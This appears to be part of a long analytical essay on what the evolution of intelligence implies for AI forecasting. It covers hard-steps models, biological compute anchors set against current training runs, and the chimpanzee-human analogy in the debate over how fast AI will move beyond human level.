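One possible reason is that evidence has been lost. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestor of plants and algae had separately done so. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived a billion years ago and died out, nobody would know that this had happened twice. Another possible reason is that the first lineage to succeed blocks the rest, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest for civilisations. Early life, for example,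 may have eaten or outcompeted any life that arose later. A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions that produced it. Life probably had to begin without oxygen, which it later added to the air.

These explanations show that an event can be unique without being improbable. They don't show that any of the five steps was likely, and Mills and colleagues say that they have not falsified Carter's model. One test is to use telescopes to look for Earth-like planets with oxygen-rich air, which should be rare if hard steps held life back and common if oxygen builds up on any suitable planet that is old enough.

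Hanson concedes that any one of the steps could have been delayed until the environment was suitable, but he objects that this leaves the overall pattern unexplained. The steps are spread fairly evenly, the gaps between them are about as long as the billion years that remain, and we see no other civilisations. If no step so far was improbable, something else must explain why we see no others, such as a very unlikely step still ahead of us.

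The even spacing is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the hard-steps model, the gaps have the same average length, but individual gaps should vary widely, like those between points scattered at random along a line. With five steps, their standard deviation should be around 80 per cent of the average. The five candidates have gaps averaging 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion, so they are more regular than chance would normally produce. Five events are too few to prove much either way, and researchers may have favoured candidates whose dates suited the model.

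Hanson's point about the absence of visible alien civilisations is harder to answer, but it shows only that some barrier exists. The barrier could be the origin of life, which engineers don't have to repeat.

If Mills and colleagues are right, most of the wait for humans isn't evidence of how hard it is to design a mind, because a computer doesn't need an atmosphere to evolve first. Carter would also lose his reason for thinking that intelligence is improbable. Intelligence would still have been slow to evolve, since land animals lived in oxygen-rich air for hundreds of millions of years before humans evolved.

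### Is high intelligence usually a disadvantage?

Arold, a structural biologist, has another explanation for the long wait. He thinks several lineages could have evolved human-like intelligence, by which he means the mental abilities and character traits that make a technological society possible. In his view, they didn't because natural selection usually works against it. The energy a large brain uses can't be the whole reason, since flight posed similar problems and animals still evolved it several times. He suspects that the emotional and social complexity that comes with high intelligence becomes harmful as it increases.

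His evidence is suggestive at best. Capuchin monkeys are clever and inventive, but they spend a lot of time on pointless harassment, and fights with other capuchins are their leading cause of death. Mental or neurological disorders affect about one person in four, and some genes that help build complex brains also raise the risk of such disorders. On some Thai islands, macaques that use stone tools have eaten so many shellfish that the remaining shellfish are smaller, so the tools may eventually stop being worth using.

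Less intelligent animals also kill their own kind and exhaust their food, so these examples don't show that intelligence makes either problem worse. The human lineage did well for 2 million years while its brain grew. Arold speculates that it escaped the usual penalties because the brain grew quickly and people were very thinly spread, which would have limited conflict. That could be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since the only species that reached human-level intelligence becomes an exception to it.

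Selection does often favour other traits over intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a better brain may need more energy or more time to mature than its benefits justify, especially in a dangerous place where few animals live long enough to use what they learn. Engineers can keep a more intelligent design whether or not it would have survived in the wild. If selection against intelligence caused much of the delay, evolution's record makes human-level AI look harder to build than it is. This would not apply if the instability that Arold describes comes from complex minds themselves, because a machine might then be unstable too.

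## How much computation did evolution use?

Engineers who didn't know how to design a mind could, in principle, copy what evolution did. They would simulate animals with brains, let the most successful ones reproduce with small random changes, and repeat this for as many generations as needed. If evolution didn't need extraordinary luck, the rerun should eventually produce human-level intelligence. Any better method would need less computation, so the amount used by the rerun would be an upper limit on what human-level AI requires.

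Shulman and Bostrom call this the argument from evolutionary algorithms. It also assumes that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution. Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s means FLOPs per second.

### Counting neurons

Engineers rerunning evolution on a computer could skip some of the steps. Computers run on electricity, for example, so engineers wouldn't need to reinvent the chemistry that supplies cells with energy. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count only the past billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. Testing how well each brain works would take the most computation, because the computer would have to simulate the brain as it grows, learns and acts, so they count neurons rather than animals.

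The world has about 10^19 insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, insects would have 10^24 neurons in total. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million people with under 10^11 neurons each, or less than 10^18 altogether.

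To fit a billion years into one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than real time. The computing power required is 10^25 × 10^9 × that needed to simulate one neuron in real time, which depends on how detailed the simulation must be.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
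| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Realistic neuron with many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end is consistent with their inputs, but the lower end looks like a mistake. A total of 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, a thousand times less than their least demanding model uses.

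The correction supports their conclusion that even a century of hardware progress would not be enough. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, the fastest machine would reach about 10^31 FLOP/s after a century, which is roughly the published low end but only a thousandth of 10^34.

Engineers could also make the search more efficient. Much of natural selection involved things other than intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that are always lethal. Engineers could select for intelligence alone, using tests that slowly get harder. Shulman and Bostrom say this could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and they know of no good way to tell which. Saving 5 orders of magnitude would reduce the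 requirement from 10^34 FLOP/s to 10^29, still far beyond any computer. Saving 25 would reduce it to 10^9, which is within a phone's capacity. This upper limit is too uncertain to show that the rerun will soon be possible.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used calculations like these to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared training such a system with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The table gives her medians and weights as listed by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI.

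| Anchor | Median training cost (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution: all animals since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10 per cent of the weight covers the possibility that all these figures are much too low. The neural network anchors assume a system that computes about as fast as a brain. They differ in how much experience the system needs before it is clear whether a change has helped, from about a second to about 30 years. The genome anchor assumes a system with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

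*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, sets out the multiplication behind the evolution anchor. Cotra supposed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one was no more capable than a nematode worm, at 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over roughly 10^16 seconds. Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate of the computation per neuron also gives 10^25 FLOP/s, so their corrected low-end estimate implies nearly the same total. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, because both calculations rest on rough guesses about very small animals.

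The lifetime anchor starts from the speed of a human brain. Cotra used about 10^15 FLOP/s, drawing on a study that Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where they both worked. Over 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. Her median is 10,000 times higher, presumably to allow for machines that learn less efficiently than brains. Epoch AI's summary mentions that things people build usually compare poorly with their natural counterparts.

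Cotra combined the anchors with trends in spending, chips and algorithms, and put the chance of transformative AI by 2050 at about 47 per cent. Many forecasters now expect it sooner. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes the gap mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the actual rate was closer to 200 per cent. The evolution anchor made little difference because the high and low anchors roughly cancelled each other out.

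### Is biology the wrong place to look?

Yudkowsky objected to the whole method in an imaginary dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to help, and Yudkowsky argued that the same is true of computation measured in FLOP.

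He adds that the computation needed to build a mind depends on how much the builders know. Their knowledge keeps growing, so the requirement keeps falling, at a rate that can't be worked out from biology. Someone who knew almost nothing about designing minds would repeat evolution. The computation this would take was therefore bound to be an overestimate, and people were wrong to think it was equally likely to be too low.

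This is a good reason not to use 10^41 FLOP as a best guess. It is a weaker objection to using the figure as an upper limit, since Yudkowsky agrees that it is too high, and Ahuja and Schmidt describe the evolution anchor as a soft upper bound. Forecasting from computation has also worked better than Yudkowsky expected. According to the 2026 retrospective, progress had mostly followed measurable trends, and a later version of Cotra's model gives a date of about 2030 once the growth rates are corrected. The retrospective's author accepts that this may partly be luck.

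A more serious problem with the upper limit is that 10^41 FLOP covers only brains. A rerun of evolution would also have to simulate enough of the environment in which animals evolved. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several estimates of how much computation this would add. Running the hardware for the computer game Minecraft for a billion years would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and hardware that models the Earth's atmosphere would add 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible beside 10^41, but neither simulation has to respond to 10^21 animals. At the other extreme, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* proposes simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom, which Ahuja and Schmidt estimate would take 10^60 FLOP. Most of that detail is probably irrelevant to intelligence, but nobody knows how much could be left out.

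The forecaster Ege Erdil tried to avoid the problem by treating the Earth as a computer with a fixed supply of energy. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. After large deductions for inefficiency, he arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of the human brain or body, and got 6 × 10^40 or 2 × 10^40 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure. But they point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so the Earth's energy supply doesn't limit how much computation rerunning evolution would take.

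### Starting from an ape

All these totals count computation from the first neurons onward. Whether they should start there depends on which change was decisive. If it came after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, nearly all of the 10^41 FLOP occurred long before it, in worms and insects. Erdil thinks that all the abilities that matter arose within the last 10 million years. If so, engineers who already had the equivalent of an ape's brain would need to repeat only the last stage.

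A rough estimate for that stage takes 6 million years, or 1.9 × 10^14 seconds, and a population of between 100,000 and a million:

(10^5 to 10^6 individuals) × (10^15 FLOP/s) × (1.9 × 10^14 s) ≈ 2 × 10^34 to 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

This is between 500,000 and 5 million times less than Cotra's total for all animals. It depends on several assumptions:

- **The ape brain is free.** The calculation takes as given a brain that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years producing. Nobody has shown that any AI system is equivalent to one.
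- **The population is a guess.** Nobody can count how many of our ancestors were alive at a given time, and the total rises or falls in proportion.
- **Every ancestor had a modern brain.** Early ones had brains less than a third as large, so the total is somewhat too high. The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s could itself be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.
- **All brain activity counts,** including sleep and digestion, although much of it may have had no bearing on the search.
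- **Bodies and surroundings cost nothing to simulate.**
- **Our line wasn't unusually lucky.** If only one ape lineage in 100 would have become as intelligent as humans, engineers should expect to need about 100 attempts.
- **Engineers search no better than natural selection did.**

The last assumption is almost certainly too pessimistic. At 25 years per generation, the calculation covers 240,000 generations and between 24 and 240 billion individuals. Each lifetime used roughly 10^24 FLOP, but the only feedback it provided for selection was the number of surviving offspring. Developers train today's neural networks by gradient descent, which calculates which way to adjust every number in the network after each batch of examples. This provides far more guidance per operation.

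The total changes again if something else was decisive. If civilisation could not begin without hands, a stable climate or a storable crop, engineers don't have to reproduce the computation evolution used during the delay. If what was missing was accumulated knowledge, they may need computation that none of these calculations includes.

### What a lifetime leaves out

The 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs by the age of 32 doesn't include the computation evolution used to produce a newborn's brain, or the computation used to discover what the child then learns. An adult who can read, do algebra and cook maize safely worked out very little of this alone. Isaac Strain's men in Panama had each done a lifetime's worth of computation, but they didn't know which plants were poisonous.

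An upper limit on the computation behind culture is all the computation that human brains have ever done. Epoch AI estimates that about 100 billion people have ever lived. If they lived for 25 years on average (8 × 10^8 seconds) and their brains performed 10^15 FLOP per second, the total is roughly 10^35 FLOP. Only a tiny part of this went into inventing anything, though remembering and teaching also kept techniques alive. The true figure lies somewhere between the computation of one lifetime and that of 100 billion, a range too wide to be a useful estimate. It also can't simply be added to the total for the human line, because both include some of the same brains.

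Like a child, a machine that learns from what people have written doesn't have to repeat this computation, but one that started without human knowledge might have to repeat much of it. The lifetime figure is therefore relevant only to a learner with a teacher or a library.

### How do today's training runs compare?

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 two years later. As of September 2025, Epoch's largest estimate was about 5 × 10^26, for xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about 3.6-fold a year, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, so the largest in late 2026 may be near 2 × 10^27. The table uses the 2025 figure.

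| Biological total | FLOP | Compared with the largest run of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One brain to age 32 | 10^24 | 500 times smaller |
| Cotra's lifetime median | 10^28 | 20 times larger |
| Human line since the split from chimpanzees | 2 × 10^34 to 2 × 10^35 | 40 to 400 million times larger |
| All animals since the first neurons | 10^41 | 200 trillion times larger |

By 2022, PaLM's training had already used more computation than the plain estimate for a human lifetime, but PaLM was nowhere near human-level capability. Matching a lifetime's computation was therefore not enough with the methods of that time. This is unsurprising if a child's brain starts with a design that evolution had already used computation to find.

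Developers also cannot repeat even the last stage of evolution by brute force. Current chips perform very roughly 10^12 FLOP per joule, so 2 × 10^34 FLOP would take as much energy as the world now uses in about 30 years. But developers may not need to repeat it, because by early 2026 the best systems could do many tasks that take a person hours, after training runs millions of times smaller than the total for the human line. This is good evidence that much human-level work requires far less computation than the evolutionary totals, at least for systems that learn from human text.

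The comparison can't show how much further developers have to go, because no biological total marks the point at which a machine becomes as capable as a person. It also favours the machines a little, because the evolutionary totals include every failure, whereas a training figure covers only the final run and omits the failed experiments that led to it and the thinking of the researchers who designed it. But even if counting the experiments multiplied the 2025 figure by 1,000, the lowest estimate for the human line would still be 40,000 times larger.

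## Does the gap between chimpanzees and humans predict sudden progress in AI?

Even if we knew exactly how much computation human-level AI needs, we still wouldn't know how fast AI will improve before or after reaching that level. Takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, might take decades or days. People who expect a sudden takeoff often cite the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two species split only 6 to 7 million years ago and still have similar genes, yet human technology, such as power stations, is far more advanced than the stones chimpanzees use to crack nuts.

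If a modest change to a brain once produced the gap between chimpanzees and humans, a modest change to an AI system might produce a similar jump. Critics mostly accept that the gap is enormous but dispute its cause. They think evolution produced a jump for reasons that don't apply to AI developers.

### A small change with a large effect

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in 2008, in blog posts that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In one post Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have watched life on Earth from the start and are now looking at the first hominids with language. One expects brains to start designing complex machines far faster than natural selection can. The other finds this absurd. He reasons that chimpanzees, which share 95 per cent of their genome with hominids, should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas,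 a conclusion that sounds sensible but is wrong.

The first observer can't explain why it is wrong, but offers several guesses. What a child learns may help it learn more, so that a small early advantage compounds. Slightly better abstraction may let a mind skip much more of a search. Or thinking may have a threshold, where adding a single missing part greatly increases ability. Any of these would make ability rise steeply with small changes in design, but nobody has shown that any of them did.

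In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky puts the human brain at about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He argues that evolution would have produced humans much sooner if enlarging an australopith's brain had been enough. That isn't a strong argument, because food and childbirth could also have kept brains small, and Arold describes the human brain as roughly a scaled-up primate brain. But the analogy to AI could still hold if size explains most of the difference, because developers might then get a jump in ability simply by building a bigger system.

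The blogger Scott Alexander gives a version of the argument based on size in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have three or four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase produced a more intelligent animal, but the second led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many adjustable numbers as GPT-2. Perhaps most increases of that kind bring ordinary improvements and one brings a much larger jump in ability.

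Alexander also uses the analogy to estimate how long AI might take to go from chimpanzee level to human level. Seven million years is 1.4 per cent of the 500 million since complex animals became common, and 1.4 per cent of the history of AI research is about a year. He calls the comparison very forced, and the result does depend heavily on the starting point chosen for evolution. If we start from the first signs of life, about 3.7 billion years ago, the same calculation gives seven weeks.

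Renfrew's sapient paradox raises a more basic difficulty. Most of the gap in power between chimpanzees and humans opened within the past 12,000 years, long after human brains had reached about their present size. Yudkowsky holds that selection for making hand axes and outwitting other people happened to produce a brain general enough for nuclear engineering, once people had added ways of thinking that needed no new biology. On this view, the long delay was the time people took to make use of an ability they already had. This explanation fits the dates well enough, but it also means that the change in the brain didn't bring sudden power by itself.

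### Why chimpanzees couldn't copy us

Hanson agreed in 2008 that humans had pulled far ahead of other apes, and asked why the advantage stayed with one species. Species can't exchange useful genes, so when our ancestors evolved better brains, chimpanzees couldn't acquire them, and the improvement could spread only as humans spread. Among people, new ideas reach outsiders through imitation and talk, which limits how far ahead the inventors can get. Hanson asked what would stop improvements in AI from spreading in the same way.

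Yudkowsky thought it obvious that humans would be as cut off from improvements in AI as chimpanzees were from improvements in us, because a person can't install a better cortical algorithm. Hanson replied that other AIs could adopt the improvements. This is a good reason to doubt that one AI would leave all the others behind, but people might still fall behind AIs as a group.

Later events support part of what Hanson said about leaks. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was a real advance, and rival laboratories were building on it within about a year of its publication in 2017. The transformer fits less well with another of Hanson's claims, which Muehlhauser reproduces, that in 60 years of AI research a system's overall architecture had made only a modest difference to its performance.

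In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson bases his own forecast on economic history. He counts only three occasions in the last few million years when growth sped up suddenly and stayed faster: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other factors had no such effect. He thinks all three speedups happened mainly because people found better ways to share innovations, and that each spread its gains more equally than the last. On this record, he argues, an AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor, and probably wouldn't let a machine in somebody's basement take over the world in a weekend.

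Yudkowsky objects that past growth rates depended on the minds that produced them. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every 18 months. If they had thought a million times faster, there is no reason to suppose they would still have needed 18 months. He therefore wants a model of how ability and difficulty interact, but Hanson doesn't trust models that nobody has tested on familiar cases. Three events are a very small sample, as Hanson partly acknowledges when he calls the evidence useful but weak.

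Hanson's position is also less gradual than people tend to remember. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he expected the next change in growth to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. He rejected the idea of a takeover by a single small project. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but a few years later it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools didn't improve their users' abilities enough to feed back strongly. Both may be right about Engelbart, whose tools could not invent anything themselves.

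### What was evolution selecting for?

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote the most influential reply to the chimpanzee analogy. He argued that natural selection favours traits that help animals leave descendants in their current environment. Technology and science contribute almost nothing to a chimpanzee's reproductive success, so there could be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at both but that selection would not favour. Once our ancestors' circumstances changed and these abilities began to help them reproduce, selection could favour the simple changes one after another. On his account, human power then rose quickly because evolution had left easy improvements unmade for so long.

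Selection also acts mostly on individuals, and an individual who teaches others may gain little from it, however much the group benefits. Developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage. If an easy change would make a product much more useful, somebody should make it early, before a backlog of such changes can build up. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs ever better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales leap, but only because its managers had overlooked something obvious for years.

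Christiano's positive case for gradual progress is that people can usually build a slightly worse version of something before they build the best one, and that the worse version is usually almost as useful. He draws a testable prediction from this, that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing by a little under 3 per cent a year, so he expects it to grow by about 19 per cent a year for four years before it grows by 100 per cent in one. Most economists would call that wildly fast, though it is slow compared with what Yudkowsky expects. Alexander reports that Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

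Yudkowsky thinks chimpanzees are useless for building a nuclear plant because the task draws on many fields that no ancestor ever faced, and only a general mind can handle them all. He accepts that progress towards generality may follow a somewhat different curve when developers aim for it. But he thinks human evolution shows that a small addition to a mind suited to a chimpanzee's problems can produce one that copes with almost anything. If so, AI developers could come across such an addition too.

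Christiano's argument doesn't rule out sudden progress in AI. He explains why evolution might have reached a stage of rapid improvement late, but AI developers who reach that stage earlier could still see sudden gains. Whether they do depends on whether intermediate designs are useful enough to reward each step.

### Ngo's two questions

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo assessed Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He separates general thinking and social skills, which chimpanzees have to a fair degree, from cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching, which they seriously lack. He considers three explanations for this lack and gives a rough probability that each is the most important.

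| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence | Implication for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are of little use without near-human thinking and social skills | 40% | usefulness could jump once other abilities are good enough |
| Selection doesn't directly favour the skills | 45% | supports Christiano |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without near-human thinking and social skills | 15% | new skills could come quickly once others are in place |

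Ngo supports the first explanation with Lewis and Laland's finding that culture becomes far more valuable as copying gets more accurate. A small gain in memory or attention could then make culture suddenly worthwhile. A commenter on his post reasonably objected that some skills are harder to teach than others. Each skill may have its own threshold, so the number of teachable skills could still grow smoothly.

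The second explanation works because culture requires at least two individuals. A speaker needs a listener, the listener may be deceived, and a teacher may get nothing in return. But animals have overcome similar obstacles to other kinds of helping, often by starting with relatives, so it is puzzling that none did so for culture if culture would have been so valuable. Ngo still ranks this explanation first, because he can imagine breeders giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills within a few thousand years. His evidence for the third explanation is that human infants learn language so easily that the ability looks like a very complicated adaptation.

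He is then 50 per cent confident that there are simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals that would make them much better at accumulating culture, but only 30 per cent confident that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Christiano's reply seems to need both claims to be true, and if the two are independent, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent. One reader made this calculation and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo answered that an argument this many steps removed from the original claim leaves out most of what matters, and may not even address the right question. He was right to be cautious, because the analogy could still be unsound even if Christiano's reply to it fails.

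Ngo's doubts about developers are the most useful part of the post. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on their limits in 1969, so the field can overlook something important. How suddenly AI improves when a missing insight is found depends on how insights combine with computing power. If more computing power can replace a missing insight, steady growth in computing smooths out progress. If an insight multiplies what computing power can achieve, a late discovery causes a larger jump than an early one. Ngo tentatively thought AI was moving towards the second case.

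Developers also leave the details of a network to gradient descent, often without understanding the result. If they can't specify the ability they want, they may train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the ability develops too. Training would then select for one thing and produce another, as natural selection did in our ancestors.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected to treating evolution's neglect of culture as an oversight. He gave the example of a physics student who takes up abstract algebra for a research problem and learns it unusually fast. The student's knowledge of algebra jumps suddenly because the student had been learning physics until then, not because the student had a poor method of learning algebra. Shah argued that evolution, similarly, had been selecting for something other than culture, rather than selecting for culture badly. On this view, even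 developers who searched as blindly as evolution would make continuous progress if they kept judging systems by usefulness.

Ngo replied that culture eventually helps survival a great deal, so one can equally well describe evolution as pursuing fitness badly. To clarify their disagreement, he suggested a thought experiment in which breeders select, in every generation, the monkeys that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought this path to civilisation would be much smoother than ours was, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would not be much smoother.

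Shah is right that what a search selects for matters more than how skilfully it searches. But AI development selects at two levels. Within a training run, gradient descent rewards predicting text or passing tests that a computer can mark. Broad usefulness is partly a by-product, so a single run can still produce surprises. Between models, researchers and customers judge usefulness and abandon what doesn't work, which should stop the field from neglecting a valuable ability for anywhere near as long as evolution did.

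### If the difference was culture

Three other critics base their argument on evidence that humans differ from apes mainly in learning from one another. If the gap is largely accumulated knowledge, the difference between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer largely reflects what the engineer has learned from others, rather than a difference between their brains.

A writer on the forum LessWrong argued in 2022 that our ancestors faced the problem Henrich also had to explain, that better learning is of little use until there is something to learn. Language models never had this problem, because they could learn from the immense stock of human knowledge on the internet from the beginning. They have been under steady pressure to learn from a roughly fixed body of text, so the writer expected their abilities to improve steadily too.

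The best reply is that a model can have a library without being able to use it. It might absorb facts gradually and then, at some level of ability, begin to combine them as a good researcher does. Our ancestors had to wait 300,000 years for others to write the books, but the model would already have them, so it could gain power much faster than they did. The writer recognised this possibility but thought it unlikely because language models had been improving steadily. The assumption of a fixed library also fails once AI systems begin to add a lot of knowledge themselves.

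Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, developed the most detailed account of the trap in 2023. An animal learns throughout its life, and nearly all of that learning disappears when it dies. Only genes pass reliably to the next generation, and selection alters those very slowly. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation, that comes to

2 × 20 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.2 billion updates,

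while selection makes one. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, knowledge can build up about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. The number is only an illustration, since a brain's update and a change in gene frequencies aren't the same sort of thing. But it shows how a small leak through a blocked channel could transform a species without any great improvement in individual brains.

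AI developers don't have such a blockage to remove. They put much of their computation into training one large model, and would never run a billion steps of learning, delete the result and make a single small change to the design. They do train new models largely from scratch, but reusing the old work would not help much. If the largest training run grows 3.6-fold each year, all the previous yearly record runs together add up to

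1/3.6 + 1/3.6² + 1/3.6³ + … ≈ 0.38

of the latest one. Recovering all of that computation would be worth about three months of ordinary growth. Pope concludes that the human jump had a specific cause that AI lacks, and that forecasters should stop citing it.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* questions whether evolution left culture untouched. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond in much the same way when the animal makes a hand movement and when it watches another make one. The post treats these "mirror neurons" as machinery for imitation that could carry a lot of information from parent to child. If monkeys had this machinery long before humans appeared, it is odd that none of them used it, and some other change may have been needed too. This is a fair challenge to Pope's confidence, but not a decisive one, because monkeys are poor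 at copying new actions and these neurons may do little to pass on skills.

Another reply is that AI systems, too, may be held back by how poorly they share what they learn. Many copies of a model can work at once, but when one finds a better way to do a task, the others usually don't learn it. Developers can save the transcript for later training, or the copy can leave written notes, but much of what it worked out is lost when the session ends. If somebody found a reliable way to merge what every copy learns into all the others, each would gain from more experience than any person could have, without the errors and delays of teaching. This would be a new way of sharing knowledge, and Hanson thinks such changes led to the great accelerations of the past.

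Perfect sharing between AI copies would probably be a smaller step than the first human culture. If the copies in use do ten times as much processing as the training run did, sharing would give later versions at most about ten times as much experience, compared with Pope's factor of a hundred thousand for human culture. Existing methods already capture part of that gain. Pope thinks a fast takeoff remains possible if AIs speed up AI research or seek out the training data they need. He expects these to produce smaller jumps than human culture did, and thinks people could study them in advance because early forms of both already exist.

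Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the jump from chimpanzees to humans can't happen twice. Humans have symbolic language and technology that builds on itself, and chimpanzees have neither. He calls these zero-to-one changes. A future mind could have better physics than ours, but the step from no physics to some physics has already happened. Such a mind also wouldn't be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a chimpanzee's, since we could still describe it using physics, economics and game theory. He adds that the leap mostly happened between early and modern humans, as culture developed, rather than soon after the split from chimpanzees.

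Vinding also doubts that all humans are close together on a scale of ability, with chimpanzees just below them and AI far above. In chess, human ability varies widely. A beginner has a rating of about 300, the highest human rating ever is 2,882, and he cites estimates of about 3,600 for perfect play. Computers needed more than 40 years, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997.

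The chess example cuts both ways. A gap of 718 rating points looks modest beside the 2,582 between the beginner and the champion, but the rating formula gives the weaker player an expected score of only

1/(1 + 10^(718/400)) ≈ 1.6 per cent.

An opponent only slightly higher on the scale can still win nearly every time. Chess performance also has an upper limit that science and business may not have.

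Vinding is right that culture can begin only once, but something else could still appear for the first time. Writing appeared long after language, and few people could have predicted its effects before seeing any of them. An AI might be the first mind able to copy itself at will, or to merge its memories with those of a million others. Vinding gives good reasons to reject the claim that AI will stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees, but an AI could make a large and sudden advance even if that claim is false.

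### Has progress been smooth so far?

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single Capabilities Index. It gives index scores in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and in its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*. The scores differ by a few tenths of a point between editions.

| Leading model | Date | Index | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
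| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Epoch finds that the best score began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and estimates that it has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since then. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is close to that. So progress sped up markedly and then stayed roughly steady, and no single model jumped several years ahead of the rest.

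Individual benchmarks look very different. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the set. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best score rose from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent in about six months.

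Both patterns can come from the same steady improvement. Epoch's index rests on a model in which the chance of solving a typical problem is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the system's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak systems from strong ones. Suppose that *a* is 0.4 and *C* rises by 15 points a year. The score then goes from 5 to 95 per cent in about a year, after a long period near zero. A sudden rise on one test is therefore poor evidence of a sudden rise in general ability.

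A smooth index also doesn't guarantee smooth effects, which weakens the gradual side's case. A point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of real-world impact. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of improvement is the same.

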